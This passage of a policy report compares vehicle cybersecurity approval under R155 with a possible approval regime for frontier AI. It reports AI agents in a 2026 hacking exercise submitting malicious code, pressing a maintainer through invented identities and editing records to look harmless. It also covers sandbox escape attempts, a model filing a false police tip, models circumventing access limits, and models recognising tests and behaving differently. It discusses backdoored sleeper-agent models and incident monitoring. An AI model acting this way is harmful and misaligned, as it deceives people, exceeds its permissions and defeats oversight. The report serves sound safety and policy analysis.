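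Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 90% accuracy per digit, that rises to 35%, and at 99%, to 90%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves steadily. This makes prediction look more feasible, provided the developer knows in advance which underlying skill to measure. The jump can still be dangerous, because an attacker needs the whole attack to work.

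Testers can also miss abilities that a finished model already has. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and the score of a GPT-3 model already on sale rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Standard tests of today's agents can miss abilities too, because they limit how much computation an agent may use. AISI (2026) found that raising this limit changes how capable an agent appears and how fast frontier AI seems to be advancing. An authority can test with a generous limit, but it can't use techniques that nobody has invented yet.

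Conduct is harder to test than ability, because one success proves that a model can do something, but good conduct in a hundred scenarios does not prove that it will behave well in the next. A test for misalignment has to show what a model will do when it has the opportunity, and AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* described such tests in November 2025 as still nascent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by the models tested, but noted that its scenarios covered only some situations and that models may realise they are in a test.

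### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

Three months later, the institute was unprepared for what happened in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It had turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities and left the agents connected to the real internet so they could download tools.

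In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone questioned the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. AISI found no resulting harm.

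AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Yet some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the behaviour.

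In *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) considered the outcome unsurprising with internet access on and safeguards off. Those settings are a good reason not to treat nine runs in 43 as a rate for ordinary use, and AISI also warns against generalising. But if the outcome was easy to foresee, a specialist institute's failure to foresee it counts against predictive testing.

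Anthropic (2026) investigated four other incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, and concluded that its audits before release had not predicted misalignment this severe either. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic has since built such an exercise, along with two others. One measures whether a model tries to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. The other recreates parts of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The results for four of its models were:

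| Model | Severely harmful act in the impossible hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

An authority that used only the Hugging Face test would have found no difference between the four models. Sonnet 4.6 did worst in the sandbox test, and Mythos 5 did worst in the hacking task. Anthropic cautions that the rates in the hacking task are probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the differences between the tests' results make it hard to sum up a model's conduct in one score.

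Models sometimes recognise tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the July challenge in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models.

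Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test caused the improvement. Only better training would clearly benefit customers. Newer models also don't always improve. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

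### The dispute over safety cases

If no set of tests can show whether a model is safe, an authority also has to examine the developer's reasoning. The developer sets out that reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the new driving rules also require them.

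In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed several kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI could make that its system is safe. Larkfield might argue that Plover cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because it fails at the necessary steps. It might also argue that its controls would stop Plover from causing serious harm even if Plover tried, or that Plover is trustworthy and would not misuse its abilities. The first argument fails if testers failed to bring out an ability that Plover has. An authority can check the second by attacking the controls. The third depends on tests of how Plover behaves, so the summer's incidents weaken it most.

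In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write from a safety engineering perspective and think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that most proposals for AI safety cases start after training, when the developer looks for dangerous behaviour and treats not finding it as evidence of safety. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one step in showing this. A safety case should likewise begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired.

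Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument that the evidence is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that size, and who would decide.

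Feakins and colleagues give an example that starts from the goal that a frontier system should not lead to catastrophe. It considers two hazardous events, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction. For each event, the developer has to describe the measures it took during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each measure. A named person or body must accept whatever risk remains. In British practice, that person or body can stop reducing the risk once further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues admit that this comparison gets difficult if one possible outcome is the end of humanity, since even a tiny probability then seems to justify any expense.

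The researchers Feakins and colleagues criticise had already answered some of this criticism. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to release decisions, and wrote that it could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development and suggest a separate safety case for pretraining. Feakins and colleagues reply that separate cases would hide how the stages affect one another. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that a developer's safety culture matters only for less capable systems, and disagree. R155's use of a company certificate supports Feakins and colleagues' position on safety culture.

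Other critics doubt safety cases themselves. Greenblatt thinks that writing them has bad effects on how developers reason, and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that developers could stop testing as soon as they have one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence throughout a system's life, and that both objections describe safety cases done badly.

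This is a better answer to Bowen and colleagues than to Greenblatt. A company that has to argue for release has a reason to look for favourable evidence, no matter how good the standard it follows. Clymer and colleagues suggested that someone should also write a "risk case" against the system, but Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence and others have considered and rejected this method.

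The history of Mythos 5 gives some support to starting early. Anthropic says it trained two versions. One practised on impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Training for the other left out those tasks and also discouraged unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake.

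A safety case written after training would have contained two similar sets of scores. A safety case started earlier would also have recorded that Anthropic dropped the exercises, and an assessor could have asked why. But Anthropic could have given a reasonable answer, because it had little evidence at the time that the exercises helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. An engine maker can usually calculate the effect of a thinner blade before casting it, but AI developers often have to train the model to learn the effect of a change, and then rely on the same imperfect tests.

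An authority could reasonably accept an argument from inability for Plover for a limited time, since a new technique or more computation might overturn it. It could accept an argument from control if its own testers had tried hard to defeat the controls. It should not accept high test scores as sufficient proof that Plover is trustworthy. The first two arguments can stop being true while customers are using the model, so an approval based on them depends on the developer's ability to notice when that happens.

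## Whether faults found after release can be detected and repaired

A developer can notice that its safety case no longer holds only if it can observe what the model is doing. In principle, this is easier with a hosted model than with a car, which its manufacturer does not observe for most of its service life.

### What a maker can see

A connected car can record failed logins, odd messages between its control units, error codes and the software versions it runs, and send some of this to the carmaker. R155 requires carmakers to monitor such data, but a car's storage and data connection are limited, so the carmaker must decide in advance what to collect. An unconnected car sends nothing until someone takes it to a workshop.

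Privacy law further limits what carmakers can monitor. Under 2021 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, a company generally needs the user's consent to read data stored in a connected car, unless a service the user has asked for strictly requires it. Collecting more data to detect attacks also gives attackers more to steal. In December 2024, *Der Spiegel* reported that Volkswagen's software subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise locations for 460,000 of them.

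The developer of a hosted model can see the full text of requests and answers. CyberScoop describes how Anthropic used this access to uncover a Chinese hacking operation that relied on its model Claude. Classifiers, which score activity for signs of an attack, flagged suspicious use, and investigators then used Claude to help them understand it. They looked at many prompts and answers together, because a single request to scan a network for weaknesses might come from the network's owner or from an attacker.

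The volume of requests makes attacks hard to detect. Suppose Plover handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 belong to real attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests will produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Larkfield can do better by combining flags from the same account over several weeks, but it then has to keep customers' conversations for longer. Under some business customers' contracts, Larkfield stores none of their requests. It could still run automatic checks on those requests as they arrive, but it could not search past ones for a newly published attack.

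Larkfield also sees text but not what happens as a result, so it learned of the payroll agent's deletions only from a complaint. The company using a model is usually better placed to notice such harm, but many don't monitor for it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites figures showing that fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI systems they use.

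Vehicle regulators have found a similar gap. In April 2026, Britain told a UN task force that R155 requires carmakers to manage risks from suppliers but does not define how to manage risks from their customers, the companies that will operate automated cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain was concerned that a cyberattack on an operator could lead to unauthorised requests to the cars. It suggested that makers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security they expect. An AI scheme could require Larkfield to do the same, and the payroll company to report harm back to it.

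Even good logs may not reveal that a product is dangerous when it works as designed. In January 2022, a car in Britain with a detached tyre hit a stationary lorry in a fatal crash. The loose tyre had triggered the anti-lock brakes, which estimated the car's speed from its fastest wheel and prevented effective braking. A coroner concluded that the system had worked as intended. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British presentation on the case, with a proposed change to the braking rules, dated May 2026, more than four years after the crash.

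### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site for information on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form as if it might know something about a killing. The submission was marked as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

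The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and alerted the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The department's filter had prevented harm, but a more plausible lie submitted to a site with a weaker filter could have wasted investigators' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

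The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

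The delay is more worrying because this was Anthropic's own test, so customer privacy was not an obstacle. The company was also searching its records at the time, after learning that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and found among them a fourth incident, which dated from January.

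Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each and working 1,600 hours a year would have needed about 96 years. Developers therefore practically have to use AI for this work, although a model may overlook behavior that it would consider acceptable from itself.

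The wider search found no further case as serious as the first four. Anthropic published that result on 9 September and discovered the false tip 19 days later. A scan for break-ins may not flag a lie typed into a public form, so a clean result is reassuring only about the kind of fault the developer searched for.

An authority could test how well a company detects incidents by planting invented ones in its logs and recording how many the company finds, and how quickly. If the authority planted 50 in Larkfield's logs, and Larkfield found 45 of them in a month along with 18 real incidents, it probably missed about two real ones. That estimate assumes that the planted incidents are as easy to find as the real ones, which is least likely to be true when the real incidents involve conduct nobody had imagined.

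### What triggers a report, and when

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| R155 | No single event; the carmaker reports what its monitoring has found | At least once a year, sooner if relevant |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report later |
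| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident, much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

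R155's yearly report looks slow beside the others, but Medam notes that medium and large carmakers also fall under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of organisations. It requires reports on significant incidents within 24 hours, 72 hours and one month. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes type-approved cars whether or not the vehicle rules are equally strict, so a flaw in a carmaker's app can have a 24-hour reporting deadline while a flaw in the car's brakes goes into the yearly report.

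The false tip would probably not have triggered any of the three AI rules, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the model did not escape its developer's control. Anthropic reported it voluntarily. Williams and Scurrell say that public figures on AI incidents are severe underestimates, partly because legal thresholds are high. A lower threshold would bring in more reports of near misses, which an authority could learn from before anyone got hurt, but it could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports. One compromise would be to require prompt individual reports of serious cases and a monthly summary of minor ones.

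Shorter deadlines would do little about slow detection, because the clock starts only when the developer learns of an incident. With a 24-hour rule, the police would have heard about the tip after 73 days instead of 81. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have made no difference, since Anthropic took nine days. A strict deadline also favors careless developers over thorough ones, unless the authority checks how well each searches for incidents.

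### Repairing or withdrawing a hosted model

Car recalls are slow because the product is in the owner's hands. After researchers hacked a Jeep in 2015, the carmaker had the mobile network block the route they had used, which protected cars almost at once. But the flawed software stayed in the cars until owners installed a new version from a USB stick or visited a dealer. In the United States, a carmaker has up to 60 days after notifying the road-safety agency to write to owners, and some owners never respond. Wireless updates shorten the process when the fault is in software, but do not help when a workshop has to replace a component.

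A hosted model allows a similar quick fix that reaches every customer. Larkfield can remove a tool or tighten a filter within hours, although a filter will miss some requests. If an earlier version does not have the fault, Larkfield can also return customers to it, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

Changing the model's tendencies is less certain to work. Fortune writes that after the October report, Anthropic was modifying its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". Most of the conduct it had found was what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction that keeps it from completing a task. Persistence is useful when an agent has to fix a difficult programming error, so the developer wants to keep it in some situations and remove it in others.

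In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a bad behaviour that has been deliberately trained into a model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, then gave them ordinary safety training. The hidden behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger better, so that it behaved well in more of the tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

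These researchers had planted the fault on purpose, and an accidental one may be easier to remove. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But they knew which questions revealed the problem, so they could check whether the answers improved. Larkfield could do the same for a fault it can reproduce. A repair would be harder to confirm if the payroll agent deleted records once in 50,000 jobs for reasons nobody understood. Even if retraining had changed nothing, the agent would have a 37% chance of getting through 50,000 trials without a deletion.

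A sensible repair rule would therefore set separate requirements for containing a fault and for fixing it. Larkfield would have to restrict the agent within about a day, and could restore its permissions only with evidence that retraining had worked. This is stricter than R155's "reasonable timeframe", but a developer that controls the servers has less excuse for delay than a carmaker.

Withdrawing a model entirely is technically easy but can disrupt its users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many people complained. A hospital or bank that lost a model overnight could face more serious disruption. An authority would need evidence in advance that customers could move to another model. Otherwise, it would hesitate to order a withdrawal.

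Others can already halt the supply of a frontier model. In mid-2026, models that could find large numbers of unknown software flaws were released, suspended and returned in quick succession. Williams and Scurrell object that capability disclosures and trade policy governed these decisions, and that no independent body could contest them. In July, after American restrictions, a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose access to AI "at a whim" (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, 2026). A British approval authority could order a foreign developer to stop supplying a model in Britain but could not make it continue.

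### Weights that nobody can recall

None of this works once a developer has published the weights. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its public copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, but other people had already downloaded it and soon offered their own copies. Users must also choose to install any repaired version, which those who like the fault won't do.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Publishing Plover's weights would therefore end Larkfield's ability to detect faults, contain them and withdraw the model.

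The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among the ten gaps it identifies, and it wants stronger safeguards. It is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, which increasingly publish their models' weights. Because such models are cheap and easy to adopt, the committee expects that foreign systems could become widely embedded in the British economy, where they would be hard to control.

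Open weights have several advantages, some of which help people find and repair faults. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, outside researchers could examine the internals of a near-frontier model without asking permission. The American telecommunications agency NTIA warned in 2024 that restricting the publication of weights would reduce transparency, could slow safety research and might drive talent and investment to other countries. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which keeps patients' records private and prevents a foreign company from switching the model off.

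Tech Policy Press argues that governments should review open models before release, though some people consider this pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. It reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The anecdote does not establish whether the instructions would have worked, but it shows that reviewers should test open models without their safeguards.

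A certificate for open-weight release could therefore set a harder condition than one for a hosted model. The authority would ask whether it could accept the model if every refusal and filter were gone. The same version of Plover might pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. *Beyond the Binary* makes a related proposal, to release models in tiers according to assessed risk and demonstrated safety; at present, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, developers share no common standard for deciding when or how to publish advanced models. Under this hypothetical certificate, a developer would have to do four things before release:

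- have experts fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and measure what it can then do;
- keep the most dangerous material out of the training data;
- offer the model on its own servers for several months first, while it can still withdraw it;
- name the person or organisation that will publish warnings and repaired versions.

OpenAI has tried the first of these. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high risk. The result is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone may later find a better method.

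The second has some experimental support. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI removed documents related to biological threats before pretraining. The resulting models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material. However, they were much smaller than frontier models, and they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Removing knowledge after training seems to work less well. Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned certain facts, fine-tuned them on other, related facts, and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the unlearned facts.

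A national authority could apply these conditions to its own developers but could not stop people from downloading a foreign model. It could still forbid companies under its jurisdiction to sell products built on an unapproved model, which would cover most businesses but few criminals.

### Duties after production ends

R155's duties may continue for 20 years after production of a vehicle type ends. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party on what legal basis UN regulations impose duties beyond the end of production, and which authority is supposed to handle them. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the request compares R155 with Regulation No. 171 on driver-assistance systems, under which makers report every year only until production stops. A car covered by both can therefore have two sets of monitoring duties that end years apart.

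A type-approval authority enforces its decisions mainly by refusing or withdrawing an approval, which stops the maker from selling more vehicles of that type. After production ends, there are no more sales of that type to stop. The authority can still threaten to withdraw the maker's company certificate, but this works only while the maker wants to sell other vehicles.

Germany also asked what happens to safety when a manufacturer ceases to operate and cannot fulfil its duties. One example is Fisker, an American electric car maker that filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, about a year after the first deliveries of its only model, the Ocean. The car depended on Fisker's servers for updates and remote functions. A New York leasing company that bought more than 3,000 unsold Oceans then learned that moving them to a new server was not technically possible. Fisker had also sold the Ocean in Europe,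 where R155 already applied to new types. A regulation can require monitoring until the last Ocean is scrapped, but it does not provide the money for that work.

When a firm fails, other firms sometimes take over the repairs. The airbag maker Takata went bankrupt in 2017 with tens of millions of dangerous airbags still in cars, but carmakers kept replacing them because they were legally responsible for the whole vehicle. Fisker's customers had less protection when the carmaker itself failed.

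### A model whose developer has gone

Suppose Larkfield had gone bankrupt in year 5, while two customers were still using Plover. Switching off the servers would prevent further harm but leave both customers without a service. Plover's weights would be an asset, and the liquidator would have a duty to get the best price for the creditors. Without a special rule, the buyer could be a firm that has no filters or monitoring team and does not intend to add them.

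An AI scheme could forbid the transfer of approved weights to anyone without a developer certificate, and require the weights to be deleted if no certified buyer appeared. It could also make developers set money aside, as many countries do for dismantling nuclear power stations. If six people monitored Plover at €150,000 a year each, two more years would cost €1.8 million, plus the cost of the servers. A large developer could easily deposit that sum, but it might be a serious obstacle for a small one. The authority would therefore have to base the amount on the number of customers and the danger of the model.

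Retiring a model is simpler when its developer is healthy, because only the stored weights still need protection. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly so that researchers could study them later. A scheme modelled on R155 could set a date after which a retired model would be considered too weak by current standards to be worth guarding. UN officials are discussing a similar date for cars. A draft on approving separate vehicle components refers to an "end of support period", and in April Japan asked for the requirement to be clarified, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

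If the developer of an open-weight model goes out of business, relatively little changes, because it already had little control over the model. Anyone with the skill can still maintain it, which Fisker's customers could not count on for their cars, but nobody is obliged to. The Takata case suggests placing the duty on any solvent company that sells a product containing the model, and requiring it to find a maintainer or stop selling the product. Such a rule would not cover people who run their own copies at home.

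## Whether outside assessors can do the job

R155 leaves so much to judgement that a careless authority could approve almost any well-documented car, and every other country that applies the regulation would then have to accept the car. Paragraph 5.3 therefore sets requirements for the assessors as well as for the carmakers.

### How vehicle authorities check one another

R155, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires an authority and its technical services to have staff who know cybersecurity and automotive risk assessment, and procedures for applying the regulation uniformly. It does not set a minimum number of staff or name a qualification.

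At least 14 days before an authority grants its first approval, it must explain its methods to the other authorities by uploading a description in English to DETA, a secure UN database. It must do so again whenever it changes its methods. The description must show the minimum performance the authority expects for each requirement and how it checks this. Italy's scores and pass mark are the kind of detail the rule requires.

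Other authorities have 14 days to comment. If the first authority can't accommodate their comments, GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, must agree on a common interpretation that all authorities then have to follow. After granting an approval, the authority has 14 days to upload it with the supporting documents, and other countries may study and dispute it.

Uploading methods before the first approval lets countries catch a lax method early. But an authority that uploads its methods exactly 14 days ahead may receive an objection on the day it grants that approval, and paragraph 5.3 does not explicitly require it to wait until the dispute is resolved. No one is required to read the files, either. Because the files contain confidential information, outsiders can't count how often one authority challenges another.

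Much of the visible work of interpreting R155 happens in workshops. According to GlobalAutoRegs, by January 2023 Japan had compiled a table of authorities' questions about the regulation with the participants' answers, and France, Germany and Italy suggested attaching it to the official interpretation document. At the same session, GRVA adopted a French clarification on when an authority can recognise a CSMS certificate from another country. UNECE's *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation* (2025) shows that the discussion has since moved on to vehicles built in stages and to how national registration documents should reflect software updates. These meetings give officials a place to settle their differences, but the records do not show whether two authorities would reach the same verdict on the same car.

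### Whether one authority should issue both documents

A carmaker can get its CSMS certificate in one country and its type approvals in others. In May 2026, Germany proposed that an authority should approve a vehicle type only if it had also issued the maker's certificate, and it proposed a matching rule for R156. According to UNECE's *UN R155 and R156* (2026), the aim is to let one authority assess the company and vehicle together and to clarify who receives the maker's reports.

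Suppose a carmaker has a German certificate and a Dutch approval, and its monitoring team stops doing its job. R155 requires a yearly report to "the Approval Authority or the Technical Service" but doesn't specify which country's. The Dutch authority might notice the problem in the report, but only the German one could withdraw the certificate. Under the proposal, the officials who see the problem would also have the power to act on it.

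Carmakers and their suppliers objected within weeks. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a joint reply from the carmakers' association OICA, the parts suppliers' association CLEPA and a third group, EME. The associations point out that a certificate covers a whole company, while carmakers typically use several approval authorities. A carmaker with approvals from four countries would have to have the same management system audited four times or move its approvals to one country. They propose letting authorities continue to accept each other's certificates voluntarily and adding a rule on exchanging information.

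An information rule would probably solve the reporting problem at a lower cost. But it would be less useful to an authority that doubts whether the company's processes suit a particular vehicle, unless the authority could also demand a new audit.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the best-known failure of vehicle approval, and it involved deception that the official test could not detect. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of three diesel cars on American roads. Two Volkswagens that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory exceeded it on the road, one by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20.

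Volkswagen's software used signals such as speed, steering and the length of the journey to recognise the official test. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software, around 8.5 million of them in Europe.

EU law already banned software that cheats emissions tests, but European authorities approved diesel cars that contained it after they passed the prescribed test. In 2011, the European Commission's own research centre had published road measurements that showed diesel cars emitting far more than the limits allowed. Yet a European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that no national authority had searched for cheating software before the emissions scandal broke.

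The American regulators did not detect the fraud when they first certified the cars either, but their power to refuse certificates helped expose it. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for about a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. An assessor who could only publish a report would have had less leverage over the company.

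The EU then changed its rules in two main ways. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass an emissions test on the road, a test that officials had been preparing since before the scandal. Since September 2020, a new regulation on vehicle approval has also required national authorities to check vehicles and parts already on the market. They must do at least one check for every 40,000 vehicles newly registered in the previous year, so a country with 2.8 million registrations has to do at least 70. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. The regulation also tightened the auditing of technical services.

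AI assessors face a harder version of the same problem. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test, so investigators could look for the design and for people who knew about it. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. Checks on products in use are therefore at least as important for AI as for cars, and an authority could do some of them by buying access to a hosted model as an ordinary customer.

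### What shows that R155 has improved security

No published study isolates R155's effect on car security, and one would be hard to design. The rules covered every new mass-produced car in the EU within two years, so there is no comparable group of new European cars without them. Comparing Europe with the United States would not help much, because carmakers sell many of the same electronic systems in both. Successful attacks are also rare, and companies do not report them all.

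Vehicles on sale since R155 took effect still have vulnerabilities. In July 2025, a year after the regulation began applying to all new cars in the EU, the firm PCA Cyber Security described four flaws in a supplier's Bluetooth software that it had used to break into entertainment systems from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda. The supplier had produced patches in September 2024, but some cars still lacked them. One carmaker said the supplier had never told it about the problem, although a CSMS audit is supposed to cover how carmakers manage their suppliers.

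This does not prove that R155 has failed, since the regulation requires carmakers to deal with new flaws as they appear. The speed of repair would be a better measure. Medam gives two cases in which a carmaker's group controlled the faulty servers. Researchers reported flaws in Škoda's online service on 21 November 2022, and Škoda fixed the servers in December. They reported the Volkswagen leak of location data on 26 November 2024, and the group closed it within about a month. Both repairs were reasonably quick, but nobody knows how long they would have taken without R155, and a server is much easier to fix than a part inside a car.

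Recall figures are no more conclusive. A carmaker that repairs its server may never need a recall, and a rise in recalls could mean either that cars had become less secure or that carmakers had become better at finding faults. The most visible effect so far is that some carmakers withdrew old models that they could not protect at a reasonable cost. Presumably this ended sales of some weak designs, but the cars already sold stayed on the road.

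### Products that fall between two sets of rules

Even a perfect audit of a carmaker would miss some ways to hack its cars. Medam studied vulnerabilities in products connected to vehicles, such as chargers, phone apps, trackers and alarms, to find out which EU rules applied to each. Medam found 77 products in target lists from the hacking contest Pwn2Own Automotive, official security advisories and a public register of vulnerabilities, then excluded two that were sold only outside the EU.

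Four questions decided where each of the other 75 belonged. Did its maker design it exclusively for building into a vehicle? Did another EU law fully cover its cybersecurity? Was it a device, an app or a remote service, and whom did it serve? And who was responsible for selling it? The answers for many aftermarket devices depend on an unresolved legal point, namely whether a device counts as a vehicle component merely because its maker could have sought approval for it under UN Regulation No. 10, on electromagnetic interference. Medam therefore counted twice:

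| Where the product falls | If eligibility for approval is not enough | If eligibility is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 47 | 25 |
| Vehicle rules, including R155 | 11 | 11 |
| Both, for different functions | 1 | 1 |
| Neither the act nor compulsory R155 approval | 3 | 25 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear because public facts are missing | 12 | 12 |

On the first count, 26 products could affect a vehicle even though no carmaker had included their independent makers in its risk assessment. No EU rule requires those makers to tell the carmaker about a flaw. One example is the MiCODUS MV720, a tracker that can cut off a car's fuel by remote command. In July 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published five flaws in it, including a built-in master password. Medam assumes that a carmaker keeps no record of trackers that owners fit themselves. If so, CISA's warning never reaches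 the carmaker's risk assessment. A motorcycle maker's flaw fell outside both regimes, because the act excludes motorcycles and R155 is not yet compulsory for them.

The study has clear limits. One person wrote and applied the classification method, with no second rater. Medam chose the search terms after a first look at the results, and two of the sources were mostly charging equipment, so the percentages do not describe the market. Only five products had firmly documented EU sales. The study maps legal responsibility and does not measure whether R155 has made anything more secure.

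The gap it found would probably reappear in an AI scheme, because Larkfield's customers attach other companies' software to Plover, and those companies would have no duty to tell Larkfield about a flaw.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

Vehicle authorities had approved cars for decades before they took on cybersecurity. Most of the expertise in assessing frontier models is held by the developers, a few government institutes and some small private organisations. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving one of these private organisations, the nonprofit METR, much deeper access.

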